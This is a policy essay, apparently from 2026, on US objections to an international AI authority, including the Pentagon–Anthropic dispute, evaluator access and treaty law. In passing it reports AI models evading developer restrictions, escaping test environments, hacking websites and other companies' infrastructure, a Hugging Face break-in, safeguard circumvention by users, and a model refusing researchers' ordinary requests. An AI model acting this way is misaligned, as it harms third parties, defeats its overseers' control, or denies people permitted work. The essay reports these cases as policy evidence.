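| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
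| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but held that it may not punish one for speaking out. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

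The appeals court in Washington gave the military more benefit of the doubt. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

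Neither piece of evidence is very strong. Lin's ruling describes the refusals as a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. As for an executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation, Lin notes that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection to that use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the appeals court for treating it as enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. By that standard, almost any software company could be a supply chain risk.

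The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

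Some security experts side with the Pentagon on the principle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. But 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation itself weakens national security. They warned that it could deprive the government of access to advanced models and discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

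The department was prepared to give up a model it valued rather than accept two contractual limits that the supplier could not enforce. It would surely resist a foreign body that tried to restrict military uses, and would be even less willing to have commanders ask that body for an exception than ask an American supplier.

The dispute is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to rules on testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test every new version of Claude before the military uses it. If Katsas is right that an unpredictable model could get soldiers killed, the military has good reason to want thorough tests, though it may not want foreigners to run them.

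### Should elected governments decide?

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, gave a more principled version of the Pentagon's case. He told the New York Post that decisions about the military use of AI should be "in the hands of the people", meaning their elected government. In his view, a defence company that goes beyond the law and picks its own customers is replacing democracy with a "corporatocracy". In Angelo's account, he also recalled that Google left Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone footage with AI, after employees protested in 2018. Luckey said that if companies could make such choices for the country, their executives would have more power over foreign policy than the president.

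This is a strong argument against letting executives decide how a war is fought, but a weaker one against a company that only declines to sell something. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Luckey was talking about companies and Washington, and his principle doesn't clearly count for or against a UN role. If an elected president signed an AI treaty and the Senate approved it, the treaty would be a decision of the American government, and by Luckey's reasoning Anduril should obey it. He could still object that officials whom Americans cannot vote out would make the authority's later decisions. That objection would apply to the Chinese inspectors in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but hardly to certification, which leaves each decision about a company to that company's government.

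Military suppliers don't all agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supplied the Pentagon, and in September their chief executives asked the Security Council for common testing standards.

### Would controls cost the United States its lead?

In September 2026, Michael called the idea of a deal with China to slow down AI "silly". Scott Kupor, who like Michael is a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The America First Policy Institute describes AI as a "new battlefield" that the winner of the AI race will control.

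Kupor's point is sound if the United States slows down alone, but it doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal that both countries slow down together. *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (Kornick, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested talks like those that limited nuclear arms.

The effect of a joint agreement on the American lead would depend on its design. If both countries stopped training larger models on the same day, the gap between their best models would stay roughly the same. China might refuse for that reason, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. A fixed ceiling on training would let China catch up until it reached the ceiling. Michael would have a much stronger case against the ceiling than against the simultaneous stop.

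The size of America's lead over China also matters, and experts disagree about it. Emily Feng, NPR's White House correspondent, called it "pretty substantial" in both hardware and software in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes a warning from Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, that China may be closer than many American policymakers hope to matching Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws.

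Kelly and Feng also point out that the administration has allowed American companies to sell China the advanced chips it needs to develop AI. An official who believes that any slowdown would let China win should find these sales alarming. The inconsistency suggests that the White House sometimes puts other interests ahead of keeping America's lead in AI, though it doesn't refute the argument against slowing down.

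The Pentagon also does not object to slowing down a developer when the US government does it. In an October interview, published by The Information as *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael said the government could use export controls against AI companies that refused to work with it. These controls restrict what technology may leave the country and can also stop foreign nationals from using it. Michael cited past limits on encryption as a precedent and said the executive branch had many other tools, such as enforcement by the Justice Department.

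Emil Michael said the government had already used export controls against Anthropic. By his account, the government learned that users had got around the safeguards on one of the company's models and asked Anthropic to withdraw it. He said Anthropic refused and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He was probably describing the suspension that took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Michael was giving his own side of a dispute, so his account of the refusal should be read with some caution.

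Two hours is faster than any proposed UN body could manage. But that speed depends on officials having wide discretion, so a company might prefer a rule it can read in advance. Michael seems wary of detailed rules even from Congress. In November he warned of "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

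### What could inspectors learn?

The American government argued against biological weapons inspections in 2001 partly because they could expose secrets, and it could make a similar case about AI. An inspector at a frontier developer might learn how the military uses a model, how to defeat its safeguards, or how the company protects its weights. These secrets differ in how easily they could leak and how much harm a leak would do.

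Military uses are the easiest to keep secret, because the developer may not know them. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month vetting process, but it cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude or the risk score that Claude Gov records for each request. Inspectors who searched every file at Anthropic's offices would find contracts and emails, but no record of these requests. To learn more, they would need access to the military's own systems, which few people would propose to give them.

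Security flaws are harder to hide because tests are partly meant to find them. If inspectors learned how to get around the safeguards on a model like Mythos, a hostile government could use the same method to break into American computers. Testers could report the flaw to the developer and give other countries only a summary, at least until the developer had fixed it. Amodei and Altman both asked for international incident reports, and the people running such a system would have to decide how much detail to share and how soon.

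The worst loss would be a model's weights, because a foreign government that copied them could run the model itself and remove its safeguards with further training. Defence officials would have good grounds to reject the clause in Scher and colleagues' draft that lets the technical body request copies of a model, even with a promise that no other government would see them. The secrecy argument is fairly weak against counting chips, which doesn't require access to weights, and against certification, under which inspectors would examine a country's regulator instead of its companies.

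### What if another country cheats?

According to Feng's summary in September, Trump and his advisers argue that if the United States restrained itself, China might promise to do the same, then break its word and use the time to get ahead. A government that obeyed the rules would then face an opponent with better cyber weapons or military planning, and might not find out until a crisis.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris take this problem very seriously, although they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which produced a risk assessment for the American government in 2024, and they have interviewed leading arms control negotiators about a treaty with China. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October interview, they say such a treaty will not happen as things stand, because the Senate would have to approve it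 and the technology to check confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist.

They expect a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into direct talks, and they want Washington to prepare ways of enforcing a deal before then rather than give up on one. This is a useful correction to the argument about cheating, because if verification is the obstacle, a government can fund research into it now. How well verification might work is partly a technical question.

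The harm from being cheated also depends on the rule being broken. If China concealed an accident while the United States reported one, the United States might be embarrassed and reveal a weakness, but it would keep its models. If China secretly trained a far more capable model while American companies obeyed a ceiling, the damage could be permanent. Scher and colleagues' draft would slow recovery, because a country that left would have to wait out the notice period and give up its large chip clusters, whereas under certification it would only have to change its own law.

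Arms control has served American military interests before, even with rivals the United States did not trust. But most of those agreements covered weapons that the country was willing to give up or wanted to keep from others. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons fits that pattern, but a limit on general-purpose models does not, because the Pentagon is trying to get more of them.

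### Could an agreement leave the military out?

The simplest compromise seems to be exempting military systems, as Trager and colleagues' certification plan does. The Pentagon could then sign without worrying about its own operations.

The exemption would be hard to define because the same developer may sell a general-purpose model to a bank and to an air force. If the exemption covered only military use, an international authority could still stop the developer from training the model. If it covered training as well, any developer with a defence contract might claim it. The imaginary company Tamarack could sell a few licences to the navy and carry on with its training run. A Chinese company could do the same by selling to China's armed forces.

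A narrower exemption might cover only models that a government trains for itself on its own computers. That would leave a smaller gap in the agreement, but it wouldn't help the Pentagon, which buys its models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An exemption wide enough to satisfy the Pentagon would probably exclude most of the companies the agreement was supposed to cover.

Exempting military work would also leave some of the danger outside UN control. A model can escape from a test and break into other systems whether the customer is a hospital or an army, and the harm to the victims would be the same.

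### Uncontrolled AI as a military problem

The US government now treats poorly controlled AI as a threat to national security. According to Klare, the administration became more cautious after models evaded their developers' restrictions and Mythos showed how easily AI might help hackers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked the National Security Agency to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily submit these models for government review before release. A memorandum four days later required rigorous tests of AI systems for national security work and allowed the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

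Even strong supporters of the AI race accept that there is a problem. The America First Policy Institute counted at least ten companies whose infrastructure was attacked between April and August 2026 by experimental agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It proposes that the American government respond with its existing powers.

That remedy might be enough for American models, but it can do little about models from other countries, and Klare reports that experts expected others, including Chinese companies, to match Mythos before long. American officials can order a company in San Francisco to withdraw a dangerous model within two hours, but they cannot give that order to a company in Hangzhou. If a Chinese agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, the Pentagon would want an early warning and an explanation, and it would depend on the Chinese government for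 both. In September the two governments agreed on a hotline for such AI incidents, but it gives neither of them authority over the other's companies or armed forces.

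## Why do technology companies object, and why do some ask for oversight?

Technology companies disagree about whether they want an international authority to oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards in September 2026. That month Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the warnings behind such requests irresponsible, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said each company could look after its own safety. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, helped stop a federal review of new models in May, then supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September.

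Hardly any of the objectors were talking about the UN, so the best evidence of how companies would treat an international authority is how they behaved when American officials and outside testers tried to oversee them.

### Delay, and who gets to impose it

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Submission would have been voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they were in favour. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied him against the order. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March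 and still has influence with him.

The three men argued that a 90-day review would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Sacks also feared that the voluntary review would become licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a review of up to 30 days.

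Sacks's fear about compulsion is reasonable, since a developer that skipped the review would look reckless if something went wrong. The argument about delay is harder to reconcile with Meta's own conduct. In September Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held back its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). That is probably at least as long as the review he had helped to stop, so Meta could evidently tolerate a delay when Zuckerberg chose it. He could fairly reply that a company can plan around its own delay and end it at will, but can do neither while waiting for an official.

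OpenAI and Anthropic, which had favoured the May review, objected in June when the government intervened over their own models. The export controls on Anthropic led it to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported in July that both companies called these interventions excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

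A company can want rules and still object to a particular decision without being hypocritical. The government had also been inconsistent. Kahn notes that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, yet did not examine OpenAI's plans to share GPT-5.5 as closely, although that model was almost as capable.

Companies wanted more predictable oversight. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in which independent technical experts would review models. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. He compared it to Finra, the regulator that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, according to Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan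 inside the administration. Two months earlier Musk had opposed a voluntary review by security agencies, so he may care more about who reviews models than about whether they are reviewed.

An international licensing body would therefore need published tests and a deadline for its decisions to win any support from these companies. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would do badly by this standard, because a foreign inspector could refuse a training run without giving a reason. Trager and colleagues' certification plan would cause less delay, because an American regulator would issue the licences.

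### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

Complying with rules costs money, and much of the cost is the same for large and small companies. If a licence application cost $10 million in tests and lawyers' fees, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The start-up might give up, leaving the large developer with one fewer competitor.

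Sacks has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, the economists' term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, raised a related concern in May, after another official suggested licensing AI models roughly as the government licenses drugs. She replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

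The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The training threshold in the three international designs does this, but dozens of models had probably passed it by mid-2025, so the rules would reach well beyond the market leaders. Raising the threshold would spare more companies but miss some capable models. Large developers could also be charged most of the cost of testing, including tests of other companies' models. Hassabis's plan relies on industry money, though a body that depends on fees from the largest companies might be reluctant to upset them.

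This objection has the most force against licensing. A duty to report serious accidents costs a careful start-up very little until it has one.

### One regulator for many different problems

Some opponents of a global AI agency think its job would be impossible to define. Nabil made this argument to the UN in 2023 for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank in Washington. He pointed out that autonomous weapons are an arms control issue, facial recognition is a human rights issue, and poor countries' lack of access to AI is an economic development issue. A single agency would have to deal with all of these while its member states disagreed about which mattered most.

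Nabil also thought the IAEA was a poor model. Nuclear weapons need physical materials that governments largely control, whereas AI is led by private companies and depends mainly on data, software and expertise. Governments also tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad, even when they agree on little else, but they have no such agreement about the long-term dangers of AI. He preferred to give specific tasks to existing UN bodies and to develop voluntary principles.

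Nabil's objection is a good one against a UN agency for AI in general, but it is much weaker against the proposals of 2026, most of which concern only the most capable models. The 400 scientists who asked for containment standards in October addressed a single problem, and Nabil himself expected governments to agree more easily on well-defined risks. He was cautious even about those, because the UN had struggled to make progress on autonomous weapons. His account of the ingredients is also slightly dated, because he plays down the specialised chips that frontier training needs.

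### Trade secrets and outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

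The dispute was mainly about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company and see much more than ordinary testers do. The companies feared that these evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major cuts. One of Reuters' sources said the talks with Anthropic seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

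Some secrecy is reasonable. If an evaluator learned how Anthropic trains its models and took a job at a competitor, Anthropic could lose an advantage that cost it billions of dollars. But another person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that a secret about how a model works may also be the best evidence that it is dangerous.

When two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, though the researchers said its edits took out nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had, but admitted that they had chosen their words carefully,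 partly because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next accident.

An evaluator without a legal right of access depends on the company's goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, because no uniform rules govern what evaluators may see. An international inspector with a legal right of access would be in a better position, which would also make the inspector more alarming to the company. The company could not choose the inspector or end the contract, and the inspector's home country might have AI companies of its own.

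A confidential report could settle part of the dispute. An inspector might tell the authority everything but tell the public only whether the company had followed the rules. Companies would then no longer have to fear that the report would publish their secrets, but they would still fear that the inspector would pass them on. They would probably ask for the protections American chemical plants have, such as compensation for a leak.

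### Should worried companies simply slow down?

When Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" in September and Altman agreed, Sacks answered, "go ahead". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces much of his post. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission. They also have good commercial reasons to do so, because customers dislike models that misbehave and a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous damages claims. Sacks wrote that it would look like blackmail if the two companies insisted on regulation first.

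Amodei had also asked for an exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety and a coordinated slowdown. Sacks refused to consider it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with Bloomberg. He said that making a safe product was a company's basic duty and that it should not expect a favour in return. His suspicion has some basis, because competitors who agree to hold back their products are acting like a cartel. But this is also an argument for public rules, since companies do not need a private agreement if a government sets the same safety requirement for everyone.

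Sacks would rather rely on liability than on an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability makes companies careful and avoids the delay of prior approval. But it works poorly for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and the money comes after the damage.

Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with his argument in May. If a 90-day review would have let China catch up, a voluntary slowdown of the same length would too. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Sacks called it "concerning" and partly blamed American efforts to require government approval. He could say that a company would end its own slowdown as soon as China came too close, whereas a government might be slower to notice. The distinction is fair, but it implies that a company would abandon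 its caution under competitive pressure, which is what worries Amodei.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight and could not all be trusted to share what they know about risks voluntarily. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) notes that 16 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul less than two weeks earlier.

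### Is the alarm exaggerated?

Huang goes further than Sacks and doubts the danger itself. He told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end by 2030, and said the people who spread such fears while building AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang sees safety as an engineering problem and wants companies held accountable under existing laws.

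*黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026) reports that Huang, at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, listed failed predictions about AI, including that it would replace radiologists within five years and write 90% of all code within a year. These failures are a good reason to be sceptical of confident dates, but they don't show that the forecasters had the direction wrong. Amodei, writing about his own industry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. The world's survival in 2030 would also be little evidence about break-ins, which have already happened.

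Nvidia makes its money from the chips that developers use to train models, so a treaty that capped training would hurt its sales. That is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully, along with those of Altman and Amodei, who also have products to sell.

Huang's practical advice is milder than his language. A few weeks before he gave CBS his figure of zero, he said developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also distinguishes doomsday scenarios from faults that engineers can observe, reproduce and fix. For those faults, he accepts independent evaluation and supervision similar to an audit (Kiến Thức, *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*).

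Meta is less dismissive than Nvidia. Zuckerberg agrees with Huang that safety is mainly a matter of engineering, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he calls independent evaluators "industry best practice", and says Meta has committed most of its computing power to products for people instead of a race towards self-improving AI. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that alignment could limit how fast the company scales up its models. Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown, however. Its record does not fully support the case for self-regulation, because Pearl lists Meta among the companies whose models got out of their test environments or hacked websites over the summer.

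### Which objections apply even to incident reports?

Very few of these arguments count against every kind of international authority.

| Objection | Where it has the most force | Against incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Customers would not trust the owner | Ownership | None |
| Approval takes too long | Licensing | None, if the report comes after the incident |
| Costs favour the largest companies | Licensing | Slight |
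| Outsiders could leak trade secrets | Inspection, and licensing that depends on it | Some |
| One body cannot handle every problem | Any agency for AI in general | Slight, if only serious incidents count |
| Companies can act by themselves | Licensing and compulsory slowdowns | Some |
| The danger is exaggerated | Limits on training | Slight |

The objection about trust came up in June, when Trump said his team would look into giving the American public a stake in AI companies. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and critic, replied that nobody abroad would trust a company that the American government partly owned, just as Americans distrust Huawei. UN ownership might reassure a customer in Brazil, but the Pentagon would probably look for another supplier.

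Trade secrets are the most serious objection to incident reports. A useful report has to explain how a model escaped, which may reveal how the developer trains or tests its models. OpenAI's cuts to the METR and Redwood report show that this conflict is real, but also that a company can publish a good deal after an embarrassing failure. A company's lawyers would probably add that victims could use the report against it in court. Confidential reporting would help with both problems, though it would deprive the victims of evidence.

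Huang's scepticism is a poor argument against incident reports, because they cover the observable faults he thinks engineers should study. Sacks has said that American transparency and audit standards would be a "good idea" if the auditors were truly independent of the companies. He did not endorse a foreign registry, and he thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. But anyone who accepts a duty to report accidents to Washington has already accepted most of the burden on the company, and the remaining dispute is mainly about who else can read the reports.

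### Why would a company ask for rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic would like people to believe that they ask for oversight because careful companies lose business to their rivals. Suppose an imaginary company, Tamarack, finds that its new model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, and needs three months to fix the fault. If its rivals release their models in the meantime, Tamarack loses customers and perhaps investors. If every developer has to fix such faults before release, Tamarack loses much less by being careful.

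Amodei says that commercial pressure can worsen the risks of AI, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. An American rule would ease that pressure only among American companies. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its model in July, AI-related shares fell and investors wondered whether American companies would keep spending so heavily on chips. A developer that fears Chinese competition therefore has a reason to want the rules to cover China too. Amodei told the Security Council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone".

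Sacks argues that the leading companies ask for oversight to stay ahead. He describes the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their engineers would be the obvious people to consult about testing standards, and they might recommend the tests their own companies already run, so rivals would have to adapt. Huang suspects the companies want relief from existing laws, such as the exemption from competition law that Amodei requested.

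Altman's proposals fit this explanation in one respect. In July he called for a US-led forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Countries would then have a reason to adopt American standards, and OpenAI could gain customers. But the IAEA made a similar bargain when it helped countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they did not misuse it, so an offer of this kind can be good for safety as well as business.

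Anthropic's earlier request is harder to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out. In January, Amodei wrote that the right place to start was a law requiring every frontier developer to be transparent about its practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Such a law would require nothing of a start-up that trains small models.

Both explanations can be true. A seat belt rule, for example, can save lives and also benefit a car maker that already installs them.

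### How could anyone tell the difference?

The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits either explanation. In May the two leaders favoured a federal review, while two of their competitors, Musk and Zuckerberg, lobbied against it. The leaders' position would make sense if they cared about safety but could not be cautious alone without falling behind, or if they saw the review as a way to slow their competitors. The June complaints don't settle the question either, since a company has reason to dislike a restriction that falls on it alone, whatever its motives.

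Cases where the two motives lead to different choices would provide better evidence. Officials could propose a rule that binds only the two or three most capable developers. A company that wants safety should accept the rule if it covers its closest rivals, but one seeking protection from newcomers would have little to gain. Congress could also refuse the exemption from competition law. If Anthropic still asked for binding rules, Sacks's charge that it was bargaining would look weaker.

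The cynics would have a strong case if OpenAI fell behind and lost interest in common standards, or if Meta took the lead and began to support them. Hong points out that Altman has already moved from arguing that regulation would hold AI companies back to supporting a slowdown, but the summer's break-ins could explain that change as easily as ambition could.

The contracts with outside evaluators may provide an answer sooner. Independent reports do little to keep newcomers out, and they can embarrass the company that commissions them. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator, but said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. A contract that let Faculty publish a damaging finding over Anthropic's objections would be fairly good evidence that Anthropic means what it says.

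## Would it be compatible with American sovereignty and the Constitution?

Technology companies mostly object to the cost, delay and loss of secrecy that international rules might bring. The American government has a more basic objection, that other countries should not make rules for Americans at all. But the Constitution would let the United States join most of the proposed arrangements, including inspections, if the Senate or Congress agreed. Giving a foreign official the final decision on what an American company may train would be much harder under the Constitution.

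### What Trump and Kratsios said

Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the objection in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech in New Delhi on 20 February. He said AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and so must be local. He also said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He warned other governments against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and thought centralised control in the name of safety could lead to tyranny.

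In the same speech, Kratsios said the administration did want a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship and respect intellectual property. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States also signed the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the one from Paris a year earlier.

At the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said "There is no global government" and promised that there would be no global taxes while he was president, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). He also claimed "a right to remain a sovereign nation" when discussing immigration. On AI, he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

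Trump evidently accepts government power over AI companies as long as the government is American. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement would "rein things in" if necessary. Earlier that month, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), he had boasted of his administration's criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

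Kratsios explained why to the Security Council the next day. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, according to MeriTalk, and he told other countries to do the same for their own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he supported international dialogue but saw no reason to constrain AI with "new global governance structures".

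### Who should make rules for Americans?

Kratsios's argument rests on the principle that people should be able to remove those who make their laws. If Congress stopped the imaginary company Tamarack from training a model, voters who disliked the decision could elect a different Congress, but they could not vote out the head of a UN agency that did the same. A vote in the General Assembly would not solve the problem, because India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has one vote, the same as Tuvalu, with about 10,000.

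American voters would have much less influence over a UN agency than over the American officials they already obey but cannot vote out. Federal judges serve for life, and governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, have terms of up to 14 years, but an elected president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change most of the laws they apply. With a UN agency, the US government might fill one seat on the board, and could threaten to leave.

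The strength of this argument depends on what the agency can decide. Senators who approve a treaty with a fixed limit on training know what they are agreeing to, and voters can punish them for it. If the agency can lower the limit later, it can make new law without a Senate vote. The argument is therefore strong against a licensing body with wide discretion, but weak against common standards that each country may adopt or ignore, and against certification, which leaves decisions to national regulators.

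The administration itself has not closely followed the principle that the people's representatives should legislate on the people's behalf. In 2026 its officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worried about what 535 legislators might write. This was not undemocratic, since the president is elected.

Another version of the argument is that some UN members censor their citizens, and those governments should have no say over what Americans can write or read with AI. Trump came close to this argument when he called members of the UN Human Rights Council "craven hypocrites" who say little about the world's most repressive regimes.

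The danger is real if an authority sets rules for what models may say. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and China would want a vote on any global standard. Even well-meant language could raise concerns about censorship. In September 2025 Guterres asked governments, technology platforms and the media to protect "information integrity" in conflicts and to deter deception by AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Americans could reasonably ask who would decide what is deceptive.

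A test of whether a model can escape from a sealed computer has nothing to do with politics, and neither does a ban on helping people make biological weapons. Negotiators could limit an authority to dangers like these and state in the treaty that it has no power over opinions or news.

### How does a treaty bind a company?

Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, the treaty needs 67.

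Presidents have other ways to make international agreements. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by ordinary majorities in both houses. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 on his own authority, and President Trump has since left it twice. A president could probably join a dialogue or a voluntary standards scheme the same way, but the next president could leave just as easily. Imposing legal duties on private companies will nearly always need an act of Congress.

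The Supreme Court made this clear in the case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. After his arrest, nobody told him he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although a treaty gave him the right to know. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had violated this right in his case and 50 others, and that American courts had to review the convictions. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

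In *Medellín v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) sided with Texas. The justices agreed that the judgment created a duty under international law. But a treaty becomes law inside the United States only if Congress passes legislation to carry it out, or if the treaty shows that it is meant to take effect automatically (a "self-executing" treaty). None of the treaties in the case, including the UN Charter, met this test. Bush's order could not take the place of legislation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?* explains, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

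Some experts think the Supreme Court was wrong. Carolyn Lamm, a specialist in international disputes, agreed with the dissenting justices that the treaty language was self-executing, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*. But the American position is not unusual. The Court noted that neither Medellín nor his supporters had identified any country that treats the international court's judgments as binding in its own courts.

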